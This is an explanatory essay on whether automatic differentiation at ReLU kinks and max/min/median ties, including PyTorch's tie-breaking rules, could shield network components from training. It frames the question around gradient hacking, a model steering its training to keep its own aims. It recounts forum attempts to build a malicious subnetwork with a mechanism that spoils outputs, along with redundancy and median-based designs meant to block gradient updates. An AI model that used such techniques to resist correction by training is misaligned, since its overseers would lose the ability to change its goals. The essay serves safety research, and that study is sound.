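# Can automatic differentiation at nonsmooth points shield network components from training?

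## Gradients, kinks and the idea of a shielded component

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a gradient, the list of slopes of the network's error with respect to every parameter. Software computes the gradient by automatic differentiation (AD), which works out slopes mechanically from the network's code. Many functions in that code have corners, where no slope exists, but AD still returns a number there.

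If that number is zero for a group of parameters, training does not change the group at that step. A part of the network that stayed at such corners could in principle remain unchanged through training while still influencing the network's behavior. Whether this can happen depends on some calculus, the conventions of a few software libraries, and how computers store numbers.

### One step of training

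*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (Ye, 2026) starts from linear regression, where a prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the weights are the unknowns. With a single parameter w and no constant, the prediction for an input x is w·x. If w starts at 2 and the one training example has x = 3 and correct answer 9, the prediction is 6. The loss, a number that measures how wrong the prediction is, can be the squared error, (6 − 9)² = 9.

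At w = 2 the slope of the loss in w is −18, so a tiny increase in w lowers the loss by 18 times as much. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter a small distance against its slope:

new w = w − learning rate × slope

With a learning rate of 0.01, w becomes 2 + 0.18 = 2.18. The prediction rises to 6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05. The method is called "stochastic" because each step uses the average loss on a random batch of examples. In linear regression, one can solve for the best weights with a formula. A deep network has no such formula, so training repeats these steps very many times, updating all the parameters at once.

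If the computed slope for a parameter is exactly zero, the step subtracts zero and the parameter stays where it was.

### Reverse-mode automatic differentiation

The slope of −18 comes out of a program with three operations:

```
p = w * x      # 2 * 3 = 6
r = p - y      # 6 - 9 = -3
L = r * r      # 9
```

The first line has derivative x = 3 with respect to w, the second has derivative 1 with respect to p, and the third has derivative 2r = −6 with respect to r. Reverse-mode AD, which the neural network literature calls backpropagation, first runs the program forwards and stores the intermediate values. It then works back from the last line to the first, starting with 1 and multiplying by each line's derivative: 1 × (−6) × 1 × 3 = −18.

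Scardapane (2024) explains in *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* that AD needs only a rule for each building block's own derivatives. The backward pass is efficient because the loss is a single number, so one pass computes the slopes for all the parameters. When a variable feeds into several later operations, AD multiplies the derivatives along each route and adds the products. *A Step-by-step Introduction to the Implementation of Automatic Differentiation* (2024) works through an example in which an input reaches the output by two routes. In the program w + w, each route contributes 1, which gives the correct derivative of 2.

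AD computes a slope by applying the chain rule at the current point, where it becomes, in the words of *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), "a product of numbers, without a symbolic formula for the gradient". Other methods rerun the program with w slightly changed and compare the two losses, or use a computer algebra system to write out a formula for the derivative. AD never uses the function as a whole, or its values anywhere except at the current point. When every operation is smooth, the chain rule guarantees that the product equals the true slope, but there is no such guarantee at a corner.

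### Kinks, ties and measure zero

The standard example of a corner is the ReLU, which many networks apply between their layers. It is defined as ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), so it replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its slope is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. The ReLU therefore has a kink at zero, a point where it is continuous but has no derivative because the slopes on the two sides differ.

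The derivative that AD returns at a kink depends on how the program is written. *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020) gives a version of ReLU that returns 0 if x <= 0 and x otherwise. At x = 0, this program takes the first branch, which returns a constant, so AD gives a derivative of 0. If the condition were x < 0, the program would compute the same function, but at x = 0 it would take the second branch and AD would give 1.

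Kinks also occur in operations that select among several inputs. Consider max(a, b). If a = 5 and b = 3, the slope is 1 in a and 0 in b, since a nudge to b changes nothing. If both are 4, raising a alone raises the maximum, while lowering a alone has no effect, and the slope in a does not exist. Equal inputs to a selecting operation are a tie. ReLU is itself a maximum, one whose second input is always zero. In the other direction, *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (2024) builds a maximum out of ReLUs:

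max(a, b) = (a + b)/2 + ReLU((a − b)/2) + ReLU((b − a)/2)

A tie between a and b puts both of these ReLUs at their kink, but the function that the whole program computes may have no kink there. For example, if a and b both always equal t, then max(a, b) is t, a straight line with slope 1, even though a and b tie at every point.

Suppose one component computes u·x and another computes v·x, with x not zero. They tie when u = v. In the plane of all pairs (u, v), these ties form a diagonal line, the tie set of the two components. The line has zero area, or "measure zero", so a point drawn at random from a continuous distribution over the plane lands on it with probability zero. For a ReLU network with P parameters, *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) proves that the parameter values where backpropagation can miss the true gradient lie inside finitely many smooth surfaces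 of dimension at most P − 1, which also have measure zero. The usual practical conclusion, as in Scardapane's textbook, is that the chance of hitting the kink exactly from a random start is "practically null".

*On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample to the idea that rare kinks cause no trouble for the chain rule. Let f(x) = 1/2 for every x, and let g(y) = ReLU(y − 1/2) + 1/2. The function g has a single kink, at y = 1/2. The combined function g(f(x)) is constant and therefore smooth, but at every x the chain rule needs the derivative of g at 1/2, which doesn't exist. The paper also proves that, for a class of functions covering nearly everything in deep learning, AD computes the true derivative at almost all inputs. So if AD ever returns a wrong zero for a network of the usual kind, it does so only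 on a set of inputs of measure zero.

However, the measure-zero argument assumes random draws from a continuous distribution. Two components that start as exact copies of each other are certain to be on their tie set from the first step. Computers also draw from a finite set of numbers, so exact coincidences have a probability above zero.

### What counts as shielded

Call the parameters of some component c and all the other parameters of the network r, and write L(c, r) for the training loss. The component is shielded over a stretch of training if two things hold at every step. It affects the network's output, and some other setting c′ would give a different loss, L(c′, r) ≠ L(c, r). And AD returns zero for every parameter in c. Plain SGD then leaves c alone. (Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks all parameters a little at each step whatever the gradient is. That would move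 a shielded component as well, and the definition ignores it.)

Parameters can stand still in training for at least four different reasons, and only some of them amount to shielding.

**The component has no influence.** If the network multiplies a component's output by a fixed zero before using it, AD correctly returns a zero gradient for the component. The component is not shielded, because it does not affect the network's output. If the zero is a trainable parameter, it usually won't stay zero. For example, suppose the prediction is v·c, with v = 0, c = 2 and a target of 1. The slope of the squared error is zero in c but −4 in v, so SGD moves v away from zero, and c receives a gradient from the next step on.

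**The true gradient is zero, but a larger change would reduce the loss.** Suppose a component rounds its parameter c to the nearest whole number, with c = 2.2 and a target of 3. The loss is 1 and the slope is 0. Raising c by 0.2 does nothing, but raising it by 0.4 reduces the loss to zero. This component is shielded by the definition, even though AD computes the slope correctly. Smooth functions can also have flat spots. For the loss (u·v − 1)², both slopes are zero at u = v = 0, although u = v = 1 would be perfect. This flat spot is unstable, because at u = v = 0.1 both slopes are −0.198 and SGD moves both parameters further from zero.

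**The true gradient is nonzero, but AD returns zero.** This is the kind of error that could make AD itself a shield. The expression ReLU(c) − ReLU(−c) equals c for every c, so its slope is 1 everywhere. PyTorch and TensorFlow take the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so at c = 0 they compute 0 − 0 = 0. With a target of 1, the true slope of the squared error there is −2, but the computed slope is 0, so training that starts at exactly c = 0 never changes c. From c = 0.001, the computed slope is correct and training proceeds normally. A plain ReLU(c) at c = 0 is a similar case. It has no true slope there, but raising c would still lower the loss, and AD still returns 0.

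**The gradient is nonzero, but rounding loses the update.** In bf16, a compact number format common in training, the next number above 1 is 1.0078125. If a parameter equals 1 and the step would add 0.001, the sum rounds back to 1. The parameter doesn't change, but the component is not shielded in the sense defined above, because AD returned a correct, nonzero gradient. If the slope is so small that the backward pass itself rounds it to zero, the computed gradient is zero and the component does meet the definition, because of rounding rather than a kink.

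### Where the question comes from

Interest in shielding grew out of a worry about gradient hacking. *Thoughts on gradient hacking* describes this as a hypothesised phenomenon in which a model in training deliberately "thinks" in ways that steer gradient descent towards the parameter changes it wants. A model that could do this might keep training from removing its own aims.

In 2021 a group on the Discord server of EleutherAI, an open-source AI research collective, tried to build an example by hand. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises the attempt. The design had an honest subnetwork that did the assigned task, a malicious subnetwork that did a private task, and a mechanism that spoiled the honest output whenever the malicious subnetwork did badly. In a network that classifies scientific papers, the private task might be to predict a paper's abstract from its body. The components that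 define the private task and the spoiling mechanism have to withstand training. Otherwise, gradient descent gradually makes the private task trivial and switches the spoiling off. The gradient also has to pass through the mechanism, or the malicious subnetwork would never learn anything.

The post describes several ways to protect such pieces: structure fixed in the architecture, staircase functions with flat steps, tricks with floating-point rounding, and making another part of the network depend on the protected piece. The group found neither a good example nor a proof that none exists. A follow-up from the same October, EleutherAI's *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, criticized the picture of an agent embedded in a larger network as confused. That criticism doesn't apply to the shielding question, which can be asked about any group of parameters, whether or not the group has aims.

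Later attempts have narrowed the question more than settled it. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, also reports failed attempts to construct a shielded component by hand. It argues that no part of a network can shield itself while it is differentiably connected to the loss, because the backward pass computes the sensitivity of every parameter separately and SGD updates them all together. This is persuasive for true gradients, but the post lists non-differentiable points among the possible exceptions, so it leaves open whether kinks could shield a component.

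The forum post *Challenge*, also from 2023, asked readers to construct a gradient hacker under exact conditions or prove that none exists. The conditions included that training had to bring the network's weights to a chosen setting that was not optimal, and return them there after small disturbances. One reader proposed a layer that estimates the gradient without being connected to the output, but another pointed out that the layer's parameters could drift without affecting the loss. A network with all its weights at zero failed because it would not return to that setting after a disturbance. The thread contains no accepted solution. *Programmatic backdoors*, from October 2023, came closer with a hand-built network that uses SGD to store information of its own in its weights, but the architecture is non-standard.

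As of March 2026, convincing empirical evidence of gradient hacking was still lacking, according to *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* The paper argues indirectly that gradient hacking would be hard for current models under supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on questions with known answers. Even when developers with full control over the process optimise a model's weights to resist later fine-tuning, several hundred steps of fine-tuning undo their work, so a model is unlikely to do better by influencing its own training. This argument does not address what happens at an exact tie.

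Commenters on that post distinguish supervised training from reinforcement learning, where a model's outputs help determine what it learns from. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (February 2026) uses "gradient hacking" for this kind of influence, which requires no shielding because the gradients can be entirely correct.

The link to AD comes from the comments under the 2021 post. One reader suggested protecting a piece of logic by including two copies, each sufficient alone, so that changing a weight in either one would not change the output. Another replied, "What do you think the gradient of min(x, y) is?"

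## Redundant copies and the proof that they give no protection

The question about min(x, y) came near the end of a long argument over whether two parts of a network can protect each other from training. The argument began under Evan Hubinger's post *Gradient hacking* (2019), which describes a model that checks whether its objective has changed and fails badly if it has. Gradient descent uses partial derivatives, each of which measures the effect of changing one parameter while the others stay fixed. Hubinger reasoned that changing the objective alone would trigger the failure, so gradient descent would leave the objective unchanged.

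Richard Ngo, who later wrote *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, objected that such a check needs a threshold. The gradient keeps pushing the objective toward the threshold, and because training steps have a finite size, one step will eventually carry the objective past it. If the penalty sets in gradually instead, the gradient will weaken the check itself. A forum user called Ofer replied with a redundant design in which two subnetworks always act together and either one can make the model fail.

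Ofer returned to the idea in the comments under *Obstacles to gradient hacking*, a post that LessWrong's *Gradient Hacking* index dates to 5 September 2021.

### The argument from redundancy

The 2021 version goes as follows:

1. The network contains two pieces of logic, and either one is enough to produce a certain output.
2. Changing one weight affects only one of the pieces. The other still produces the output, so the loss stays the same.
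3. The gradient component for a weight is the slope of the loss when that weight alone changes.
4. So the gradient component is zero, or close to it, for every weight in both pieces, and SGD leaves them alone.

Ofer set aside regularization, such as weight decay.

The page *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies* attributes to Stella Biderman the objection that gradient descent doesn't modify a network one weight at a time, so a single step could update both pieces. Ofer replied that the gradient component for a weight is still zero if changing that weight alone would not affect the loss. Ofer was right, because SGD moves all the weights at once but moves each one according to its own slope. The weak point is step 2, which requires that it be possible to build a network in which changing either piece alone has no effect, although the two pieces together still matter.

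Redundant copies can be shielded from training at a single point. In the 2019 discussion, Ngo considered a network that multiplies the outputs of two subnetworks, a and b. Both outputs are normally 1, and both switch to 0 to make the model fail. When both are 0, the product's slope with respect to each output is zero, just as the loss (u·v − 1)² is flat at u = v = 0, although raising both outputs to 1 would raise the product to 1. If that would lower the loss, the pair is shielded at this point, and AD has made no error.

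Ngo agreed that there is no gradient signal at this point, but doubted that the pair could stay there. The outputs have to get from 1 to 0, and both slopes are nonzero on the way. Suppose a = b = 0.01, the loss falls by 1 for each unit of increase in the product, and SGD adjusts a and b directly with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step then multiplies both numbers by 1.1, so both exceed 1 after 49 steps.

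Another commenter under *Gradient hacking* recalled an informal experiment that aimed for a flat point of this kind. The commenter trained a network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to misread 3s as 8s or something similar, and to have zero gradients on those two digits. Further training on the correct labels fixed the network anyway. This is weak evidence because the commenter hadn't tried very hard to prevent the correction, but it fits the arithmetic above.

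### The proof

The user leogao, who wrote the 2021 post, wanted the two copies to be safe from the gradient at every value they might share, not just at one flat point. leogao then proved that no smooth way of combining the copies can achieve this.

Let f1 and f2 be the numbers that the two copies output. (Ofer asked whether f1 stood for a set of weights, and leogao explained that it meant the subnetwork's output.) Let C(f1, f2) be the combining function, which is whatever the rest of the network computes from the two numbers. The scheme has two requirements:

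- **Protection.** Whenever f1 = f2, both partial derivatives of C are zero, so no gradient reaches either copy.
- **Influence.** There are two values s and t for which C(s, s) ≠ C(t, t). Otherwise the output is the same whatever the copies agree on.

Now define g(x) = C(x, x), the output when both copies give the value x. By the chain rule,

g′(x) = ∂C/∂f1 + ∂C/∂f2 = 0 + 0 = 0

for every x. A function whose slope is zero everywhere is constant, so C(s, s) = C(t, t) for all s and t. This contradicts the influence requirement, and no such C exists.

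The important step is adding the effects of the two copies. When a function is smooth, raising both inputs by a tiny amount changes the output by the sum of the changes from raising each one alone. If C is the average of f1 and f2, each slope is 1/2, so the output rises by 1 for each unit by which both copies rise. If C is the product and both copies output 3, each slope is 3, and the sum is 6, which is also the slope of x² at x = 3. When both terms in the sum are zero, moving the copies together has no first-order effect either.

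Ofer questioned the influence requirement, correctly noting that C could still depend on the copies when they disagree. For example, the function (f1 − f2)² is zero and has zero slopes whenever the copies agree, but is positive when they differ. leogao answered that such a function doesn't depend on the copies' outputs while they are equal, which is a problem if the scheme is meant to stabilize different possible functions.

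The proof also shows that the second copy is unnecessary. Two tied copies feeding a smooth C together receive exactly the gradient that one component would receive if it fed g directly. If g is flat at certain values, a single component gets the same protection at those values. For example, g(x) = 3x² − 2x³ maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1, and its slope is zero at both. A component that only ever outputs 0 or 1 could send its output through this function without receiving any gradient. In 2019 Ofer suggested something similar, that the subnetworks could avoid every output between 0.01 and 0.99 because computers store values in a finite number of bits. Such a g is a smooth version of the staircase function, and leogao remarked that anyone who allows staircases can skip the redundancy.

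### Why random mutation is different

leogao later used two identical submodules to show how gradient descent differs from a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a network and keeps the ones that work. Imagine a combining function that passes on the submodules' value when they agree and ruins the output when they don't. If each submodule can change in 1,000 equally likely ways, a mutation of both changes them alike only once in 1,000 times. Selection throws out nearly all the rest, so the submodules are fairly safe. Gradient descent changes both at once, because the steepest way down runs along the line where they agree.

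A literal equality test is discontinuous and has no slope at the line of agreement, but a steep penalty for disagreement behaves much like one. Take the loss

L(a, b) = ((a + b)/2 − 1)² + K(a − b)²

with K = 1,000,000. The first term is smallest when the average of the two outputs is 1, and the second punishes disagreement. At a = b = 0, both slopes are −1. Treat a and b as the parameters: one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 takes both to 0.5, and the penalty stays at zero. A mutation that adds 0.001 to a alone reduces the first term by about 0.001 but increases the second by 1, so selection rejects it.

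The contrast depends on the size of the mutations, because redundancy protects against large random changes but not small ones. A mutation that adds 0.0000001 to a alone reduces the first term by about that much, while the penalty is only a tenth as large, so selection keeps the mutation. In the limit of small mutations, a simple genetic algorithm follows the gradient on average, with added random noise.

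### How fast the copies can move together

A commenter replied to leogao that the example works in idealized mathematics but not in practice. Ordinary gradient descent slows down when the loss curves much more sharply in some directions than in others, and the ratio between these curvatures is called the condition number. A sharp equality check makes this ratio enormous, so descent along the line of agreement should be extremely slow.

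In the example above, the ratio is 4 million, so any learning rate above 0.0000005 makes a disagreement between a and b grow at each step. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, the copies need about 1.4 million steps to cover half the distance from 0 to 1. A learning rate of 0.5 works only if a and b are exactly equal. If rounding left them 10⁻¹⁶ apart, the difference would grow to about 800 in three steps.

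The line of agreement also has to be straight. Suppose one copy computes u·x and the other v²·x. They agree on the curve u = v², and a step along its tangent from u = v = 1 to u = 1.02 and v = 1.01 leaves the coefficients 0.0001 apart. The commenter concluded that descent would have to take tiny steps to stay on the line.

One response was that the check could not be perfectly sharp, because its own arithmetic is inexact. It would have a narrow band of tolerance, and by symmetry the copies should stay in the middle of it. The objector accepted the band but said that numerical noise or a curved line would break the symmetry. Someone else pointed out that submodules trained by SGD are never exactly equal, and that many training recipes also use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. The band would therefore have to be fairly wide, or the network would fail all the time.

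A wide band removes most of the difficulty, because with K = 1 instead of a million, the limit on the learning rate rises to 0.5. Even with the sharp check, the computed gradient at the tie is −1 for each copy, so the copies are not shielded. They could still be almost unchanged at the end of a training run, which may be enough for someone trying to protect them. But that person would first have to build a network that works with so little tolerance, and training would have to keep it that way.

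### Pieces that are not copies

Ofer thought leogao had misread the idea, which involved different computations that fail on the same inputs. It did not involve identical modules or a dedicated piece of logic that compared them, and Ofer agreed that SGD would remove such a piece. In Ofer's example, an image classifier relies on one computation for how many legs an animal has and another for how large it is. Each contains malicious logic, and both fail on certain inputs. Either failure alone spoils the classification, so repairing only one has almost no effect on the loss. In 2019 Ofer had given a similar example with cats and dogs, in which one subnetwork falsely detects whiskers and the other falsely detects cat eyes.

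leogao answered that if changing both pieces at once would affect the loss, SGD would do it. Ofer said this was wrong, because SGD doesn't change a weight whose own slope is zero. leogao replied that in a differentiable function, two zero slopes mean that changing both has no effect either.

Ofer and leogao were talking about changes of different sizes. By the addition step of the proof, leogao is right about very small changes, but Ofer is right about larger ones, as the product at a = b = 0 shows.

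The proof doesn't require identical copies. Let a and b be the strengths of the two malicious pieces, and let them change along any smooth path from one setting to another. At each point of the path, the rate at which the loss changes is the slope in a times the speed of a, plus the slope in b times the speed of b. If both slopes are zero the whole way, the loss at the end equals the loss at the start. So if a smooth path leads to a better setting, there is a nonzero slope somewhere along it. This holds however much the legs and the size differ. Ofer's design can still have a flat spot, where training stalls if it lands there exactly, and the gradient is small nearby.

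Ngo asked what would make the two pieces fail at the same time. Ofer suggested that both could take the same activation, a number computed earlier in the network, as input and fail when it was above a threshold. Ngo replied that gradient descent would then reduce the weights used to calculate that activation. This is the function g in another form, since changing the shared input changes both pieces together. If each piece responds gradually to the activation, gradient descent has a slope to follow, except where the response is flat. If each piece switches abruptly, there may be no slope, but then a single abrupt switch would block the gradient just as well.

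It is also unclear how such a pair would arise. A commenter called Not Relevant found it confusing that a network would build a second mechanism when one of the two seems useless. Ofer answered that both subnetworks might do general reasoning and help reduce the loss until some point in training. Ofer had said in 2019 that the argument was only about whether these mechanisms can exist, not whether they are easy to construct or likely to appear by chance.

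### The proof at a kink

This argument relies on the addition step, which requires C to be differentiable where the copies agree. leogao did not want to require differentiability everywhere, because that would exclude the ReLU. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* instead requires C to be continuous everywhere and differentiable except on a countable set, meaning one whose points can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The post uses the Cantor function to explain why continuity alone is too weak. This function climbs from 0 to 1 without a jump, but its slope is zero at almost every point, and all the climbing happens on an uncountable set of measure zero.

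Under leogao's condition the proof is sound. A continuous function whose slope is zero at all but countably many points is constant, so g is still constant. A comment in the thread adds that all ReLU networks meet the condition, but this is true only for functions of one variable. ReLU(x) has a single kink, while max(a, b) has a kink at every point of the line a = b, which contains uncountably many points. The proof needs derivatives at exactly these points. The condition therefore excludes the maximum, the minimum and most ReLU networks. Allowing exceptions on any set of measure zero would include them, but the whole line a = b could then be an exception.

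Someone in the thread asked about the minimum. When x and y are equal, it behaves like the maximum with the directions reversed. Lowering x alone lowers min(x, y), but raising x alone does not change it, so the partial derivative with respect to x does not exist. The redundancy argument requires this derivative to be zero, and leogao's proof requires it to exist, so neither applies.

In both cases the redundancy works in only one direction, and nothing better is possible with two copies. (The derivation from here on is this text's own, not the thread's.) Suppose that changing either copy alone never affects the output, whatever value the copies share. If both start at s and the second changes to t, the output must still be C(s, s). If both start at t and the first changes to s, the output must still be C(t, t). Both changes produce (s, t), so C(s, s) = C(t, t), which means the value the copies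 share has no effect on the output. This argument uses no derivatives, so it holds for every combining function, smooth or not.

It fails for three copies. From (s, t, t), changing one copy gives three t's, but getting to three s's takes two changes. The output can follow the majority, and the median does this. The median of three numbers is the one in the middle when they are sorted, and a network can compute it from maxima and minima:

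median(a, b, c) = max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c))

Suppose all three copies output the same number t, and a then changes to t + h. The sorted list is t, t, t + h if h is positive and t + h, t, t if h is negative, so the middle number is still t, however large h is. The partial derivative with respect to a therefore exists and equals zero. The same is true for b and c, and for every t.

If all three copies change by h, though, the median changes by h as well. In the notation of the proof, g(x) = median(x, x, x) = x, so g′(x) = 1. The chain rule would give

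∂/∂a + ∂/∂b + ∂/∂c = 0 + 0 + 0 = 0

and this is wrong at every t. The median has partial derivatives at these points but is not differentiable there. To be differentiable, a function has to look like a flat plane close up, so that its slope in any direction is a weighted sum of its slopes along the axes. If a, b and c move away from the tie at speeds p, q and r, the median moves at the speed median(p, q, r). That is 0 for the speeds (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), but 1 for their sum, (1, 1, 1). It is also 1 for (1, 1, 0), so moving two of the copies is enough.

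A network can contain three copies of the one-parameter model w·x, each with w = 2, and predict their median. With an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9, the squared error is 9, the same as for a single copy. Changing any one of the three weights, by any amount, leaves the error at 9, so all three true partial derivatives are zero. SGD that used these derivatives would leave the weights at 2, even though changing all three to 3 would reduce the error to zero. Steps 2 and 3 of the redundancy argument therefore hold exactly at every value the copies share, which leogao's proof shows is impossible for smooth functions.

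But AD finds a slope by applying a fixed rule to each maximum and minimum in the program, not by changing one copy and watching the output. When all three copies are equal, all of these operations are at a tie, so the slope AD returns depends on how the rule handles ties.

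## What frameworks return at kinks and ties

PyTorch and TensorFlow are widely used frameworks, or software libraries for building and training neural networks. Their developers write a derivative rule for each operation. Calculus determines the derivative of a smooth operation, but at a kink or a tie the developers have to choose a value. When a network takes the median of three equal copies, that value determines whether training changes them.

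### PyTorch's six rules

PyTorch's *autograd.rst*, the documentation file on AD in version 2.6, lists six rules in order of priority:

1. If the operation is differentiable at the current point, use the true gradient.
2. If it is convex, at least near that point, use the subgradient of minimum norm.
3. If it is concave, use the supergradient of minimum norm.
4. If it has a value at the point, extend the gradient by continuity. The result can be infinite, and if several values are possible, any of them will do.
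5. If it has no value there, like the square root of −1, the gradient is arbitrary. Most operations return NaN ("not a number"), which marks an undefined result.
6. If the operation is random, trying to differentiate it causes an error.

PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the same page for version 2.1, has the same list.

Rules 2 and 3 cover most kinks and ties. A convex function, such as ReLU or |x|, never bends downwards. A subgradient is the slope of a line that touches the graph at the point and never rises above the graph. At zero, every slope from 0 to 1 qualifies for ReLU, and every slope from −1 to 1 for |x|. PyTorch uses the subgradient with minimum norm, meaning the one closest to zero, which is 0 for both functions. A supergradient is the equivalent for concave functions, which never bend upwards, and its line never falls below the graph.

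At a tie, the subgradients of max(a, b) are the pairs (p, 1 − p), with p between 0 and 1. The squared length p² + (1 − p)² is smallest at p = 1/2, which gives (0.5, 0.5). A reply in the forum thread *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions* explains that PyTorch uses this pair to ensure a descent direction. Suppose a = b = 4 and we use gradient descent to lower the maximum, with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step with the subgradient (1, 0), a falls to 3.9 but b stays at 4, so the maximum doesn't change. With (0.5, 0.5), both fall to 3.95, and so does the maximum.

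This justification works only if a lower output also means a lower loss. ReLU is already at its minimum when its input is zero, so a slope of 0 is right for minimizing ReLU itself. But if the loss would fall when ReLU's output rises, the same slope of 0 blocks that improvement.

### The slope of each operation

No part of PyTorch checks whether an operation is convex. In the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, a developer confirmed that the team applies the rules by hand when writing each formula. PyTorch's *derivatives.yaml* contains the formulas, which give these slopes:

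| Operation | Point | Computed slope | Minimum norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `relu(x)` | x = 0 | 0 | yes |
| `abs(x)` | x = 0 | 0 | yes |
| `maximum(a, b)`, `minimum(a, b)` | a = b | 1/2 each | yes |
| `fmax(a, b)`, `fmin(a, b)` | a = b | 1 for a, 0 for b | no |
| `max`, `min` of a whole array | k tied elements | 1/k each | yes |
| `amax`, `amin` along one dimension | k tied elements | 1/k each | yes |
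| `max`, `min` along one dimension | k tied elements | 1 for the element at the returned index, 0 for the others | no |
| `median` of a whole array | three equal elements | 1/3 each | neither convex nor concave |
| `median` along one dimension | three equal elements | 1 for the element at the returned index, 0 for the others | neither convex nor concave |
| `clamp(x, low, high)` | x = low or x = high | 1 | no |
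| `sqrt(x)` | x = 0 | infinite | no supergradient exists |

PyTorch's developers deliberately broke the minimum-norm rule for `clamp`, which limits a number to a range. Near the lower bound the function is convex, and its smallest subgradient at the bound is 0. PyTorch returns 1 at the bounds instead because, according to a comment beside the formula, having a gradient there helps in practice. A component whose output is exactly on a bound therefore receives a gradient.

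As a result, PyTorch returns different slopes for ReLU at zero depending on how the programmer writes it. `relu(x)` gives 0, `maximum(x, 0)` gives 1/2, and `clamp_min(x, 0)` gives 1. With `fmax`, the slope also depends on the order of the arguments, so `fmax(x, 0)` gives 1 and `fmax(0, x)` gives 0.

Lee and colleagues report that TensorFlow and PyTorch both return 0 for the derivative of ReLU at zero and infinity for the derivative of the square root at zero. They point out that the infinite derivative causes an error in sqrt(0·x). This function is zero for every x, so its true slope is 0, but both frameworks compute 0 × ∞, which is NaN. If x were a parameter, SGD would subtract NaN from it and turn it into NaN, which is a serious failure but does not leave the parameter unchanged.

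### Why some ties go to a single element

The forum thread *Different behaviour when min/max reduce over all vs dim* begins with a user who took the minimum of the array [0.1, 0.3, 0.1] in two ways. Both returned 0.1, but the gradient was [0.5, 0, 0.5] when the minimum was taken over the whole array and [1, 0, 0] when it was taken along the array's only dimension.

A PyTorch developer explained that `min` over a whole tensor and `min` along a dimension are different operations with the same name. The first returns only a value, but the second also returns the index of one of the smallest elements, so the whole gradient has to go to that element. `amin` and `amax` return no index and split the gradient evenly among tied elements, including along a dimension. The `torch.amax` documentation describes the same difference.

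Another participant thought consistency mattered more and asked for a real case where someone would want the minimum-norm subgradient. The developer replied that the inconsistency was in the names and that changing them would break existing code for no practical gain. The example with a = b = 4 is at least a small case where the choice matters, because sending the whole slope to one input wastes a step.

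Max pooling, which many image networks use to shrink an image, replaces each small patch with its largest value. In the same thread, a user applied max pooling to a patch of four ones and found that one element got a slope of 1 and the rest got 0. The operation returned no index here, so by the developer's reasoning each element should have got 0.25. The developer agreed that this was a bug but saw little interest in fixing it.

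PyTorch has also handled ties in whole arrays differently in the past. According to the developer, an earlier version gave every tied minimum a slope of 1. That is not a subgradient of any kind. With two tied elements, it implies that raising both by 0.1 raises the minimum by 0.2, when the minimum actually rises by 0.1. Another version gave the whole gradient to the first matching element. PyTorch's *Evenly distribute output grad into all matching inputs for min/max/median* replaced that rule with an even split and included a test that three tied elements get 1/3 each.

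`torch.max` began splitting gradients evenly between tied values in version 1.7, according to a reply in *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*. The reply also warns users not to rely on PyTorch's internal backward functions, because they may change. If a particular tie rule shields a component from training, a software update could remove that protection.

### Three copies under PyTorch's median

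These rules determine the gradients PyTorch returns for the three copies of w·x from the redundancy argument, each with w = 2, an input of 3 and a correct answer of 9. All three true partial derivatives are zero, but PyTorch does not return zero for all three.

When the median is taken over the whole array, each of the three weights gets a slope of −6, a third of the −18 that a single copy would get. At a learning rate of 0.01, all three weights rise to 2.06. The prediction becomes 6.18, and the loss falls from 9 to about 7.95. The weights are still tied, so the next step also moves them together.

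With the median along a dimension, one weight gets the whole slope of −18 and rises to 2.18, while the others stay at 2. The three outputs are now 6.54, 6 and 6, so the median is still 6 and the loss is still 9. On the second step, the median returns the index of one of the two copies that output 6, and that copy's weight also rises to 2.18. The median is then 6.54 and the loss is about 6.05. The third weight is still 2, and its slope is correctly zero. The median of 6.54, 6.54 and any third number is 6.54, so changing this weight alone cannot affect the loss.

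A comment in PyTorch's formula file describes the rule for the median along a dimension as incorrect in theory when the middle of the sorted list falls inside a run of equal values. According to the comment, the gradient exists in that case and is essentially zero. The partial derivatives are zero, but the median is not differentiable at such a point. PyTorch's current rule lets training continue, whereas returning zeros would leave the three copies stuck at 2.

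A programmer can also build the median out of two-argument operations, as max(min(a, b), min(max(a, b), c)). Suppose all three inputs are equal and each operation splits the slope evenly at a tie. The outer maximum then passes half of the slope to each of its arguments. The first argument, min(a, b), passes 1/4 to a and 1/4 to b. The second passes 1/4 to c and 1/4 to max(a, b), which adds 1/8 to a and 1/8 to b. The computed slopes are therefore 3/8 for a, 3/8 for b and 1/4 for c. None is zero, but they differ from the 1/3 each that PyTorch gives when the median is a single operation.

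### Reasonable rules, wrong answers

Each rule in the table can be defended for its own operation. The trouble starts when a program combines several operations.

The earlier example ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope should be 1. Let s be the slope that a framework uses for ReLU at zero. At x = 0, each term contributes s, because the two minus signs in the second term cancel, so AD returns 2s. The computed slope is 0 with `relu`, where s = 0; the correct 1 with `maximum(x, 0)`, where s = 1/2; and 2 with `clamp_min(x, 0)`, where s = 1.

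No fixed slope s for ReLU at zero gives the correct derivative in every program. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its derivative is 1, but AD returns 2s at zero, which is correct only if s = 1/2. Applying ReLU twice has the same effect as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(ReLU(−x)) also equals x. For this program, AD multiplies two slopes in each term and returns 2s², which is 1/2 instead of 1 when s = 1/2.

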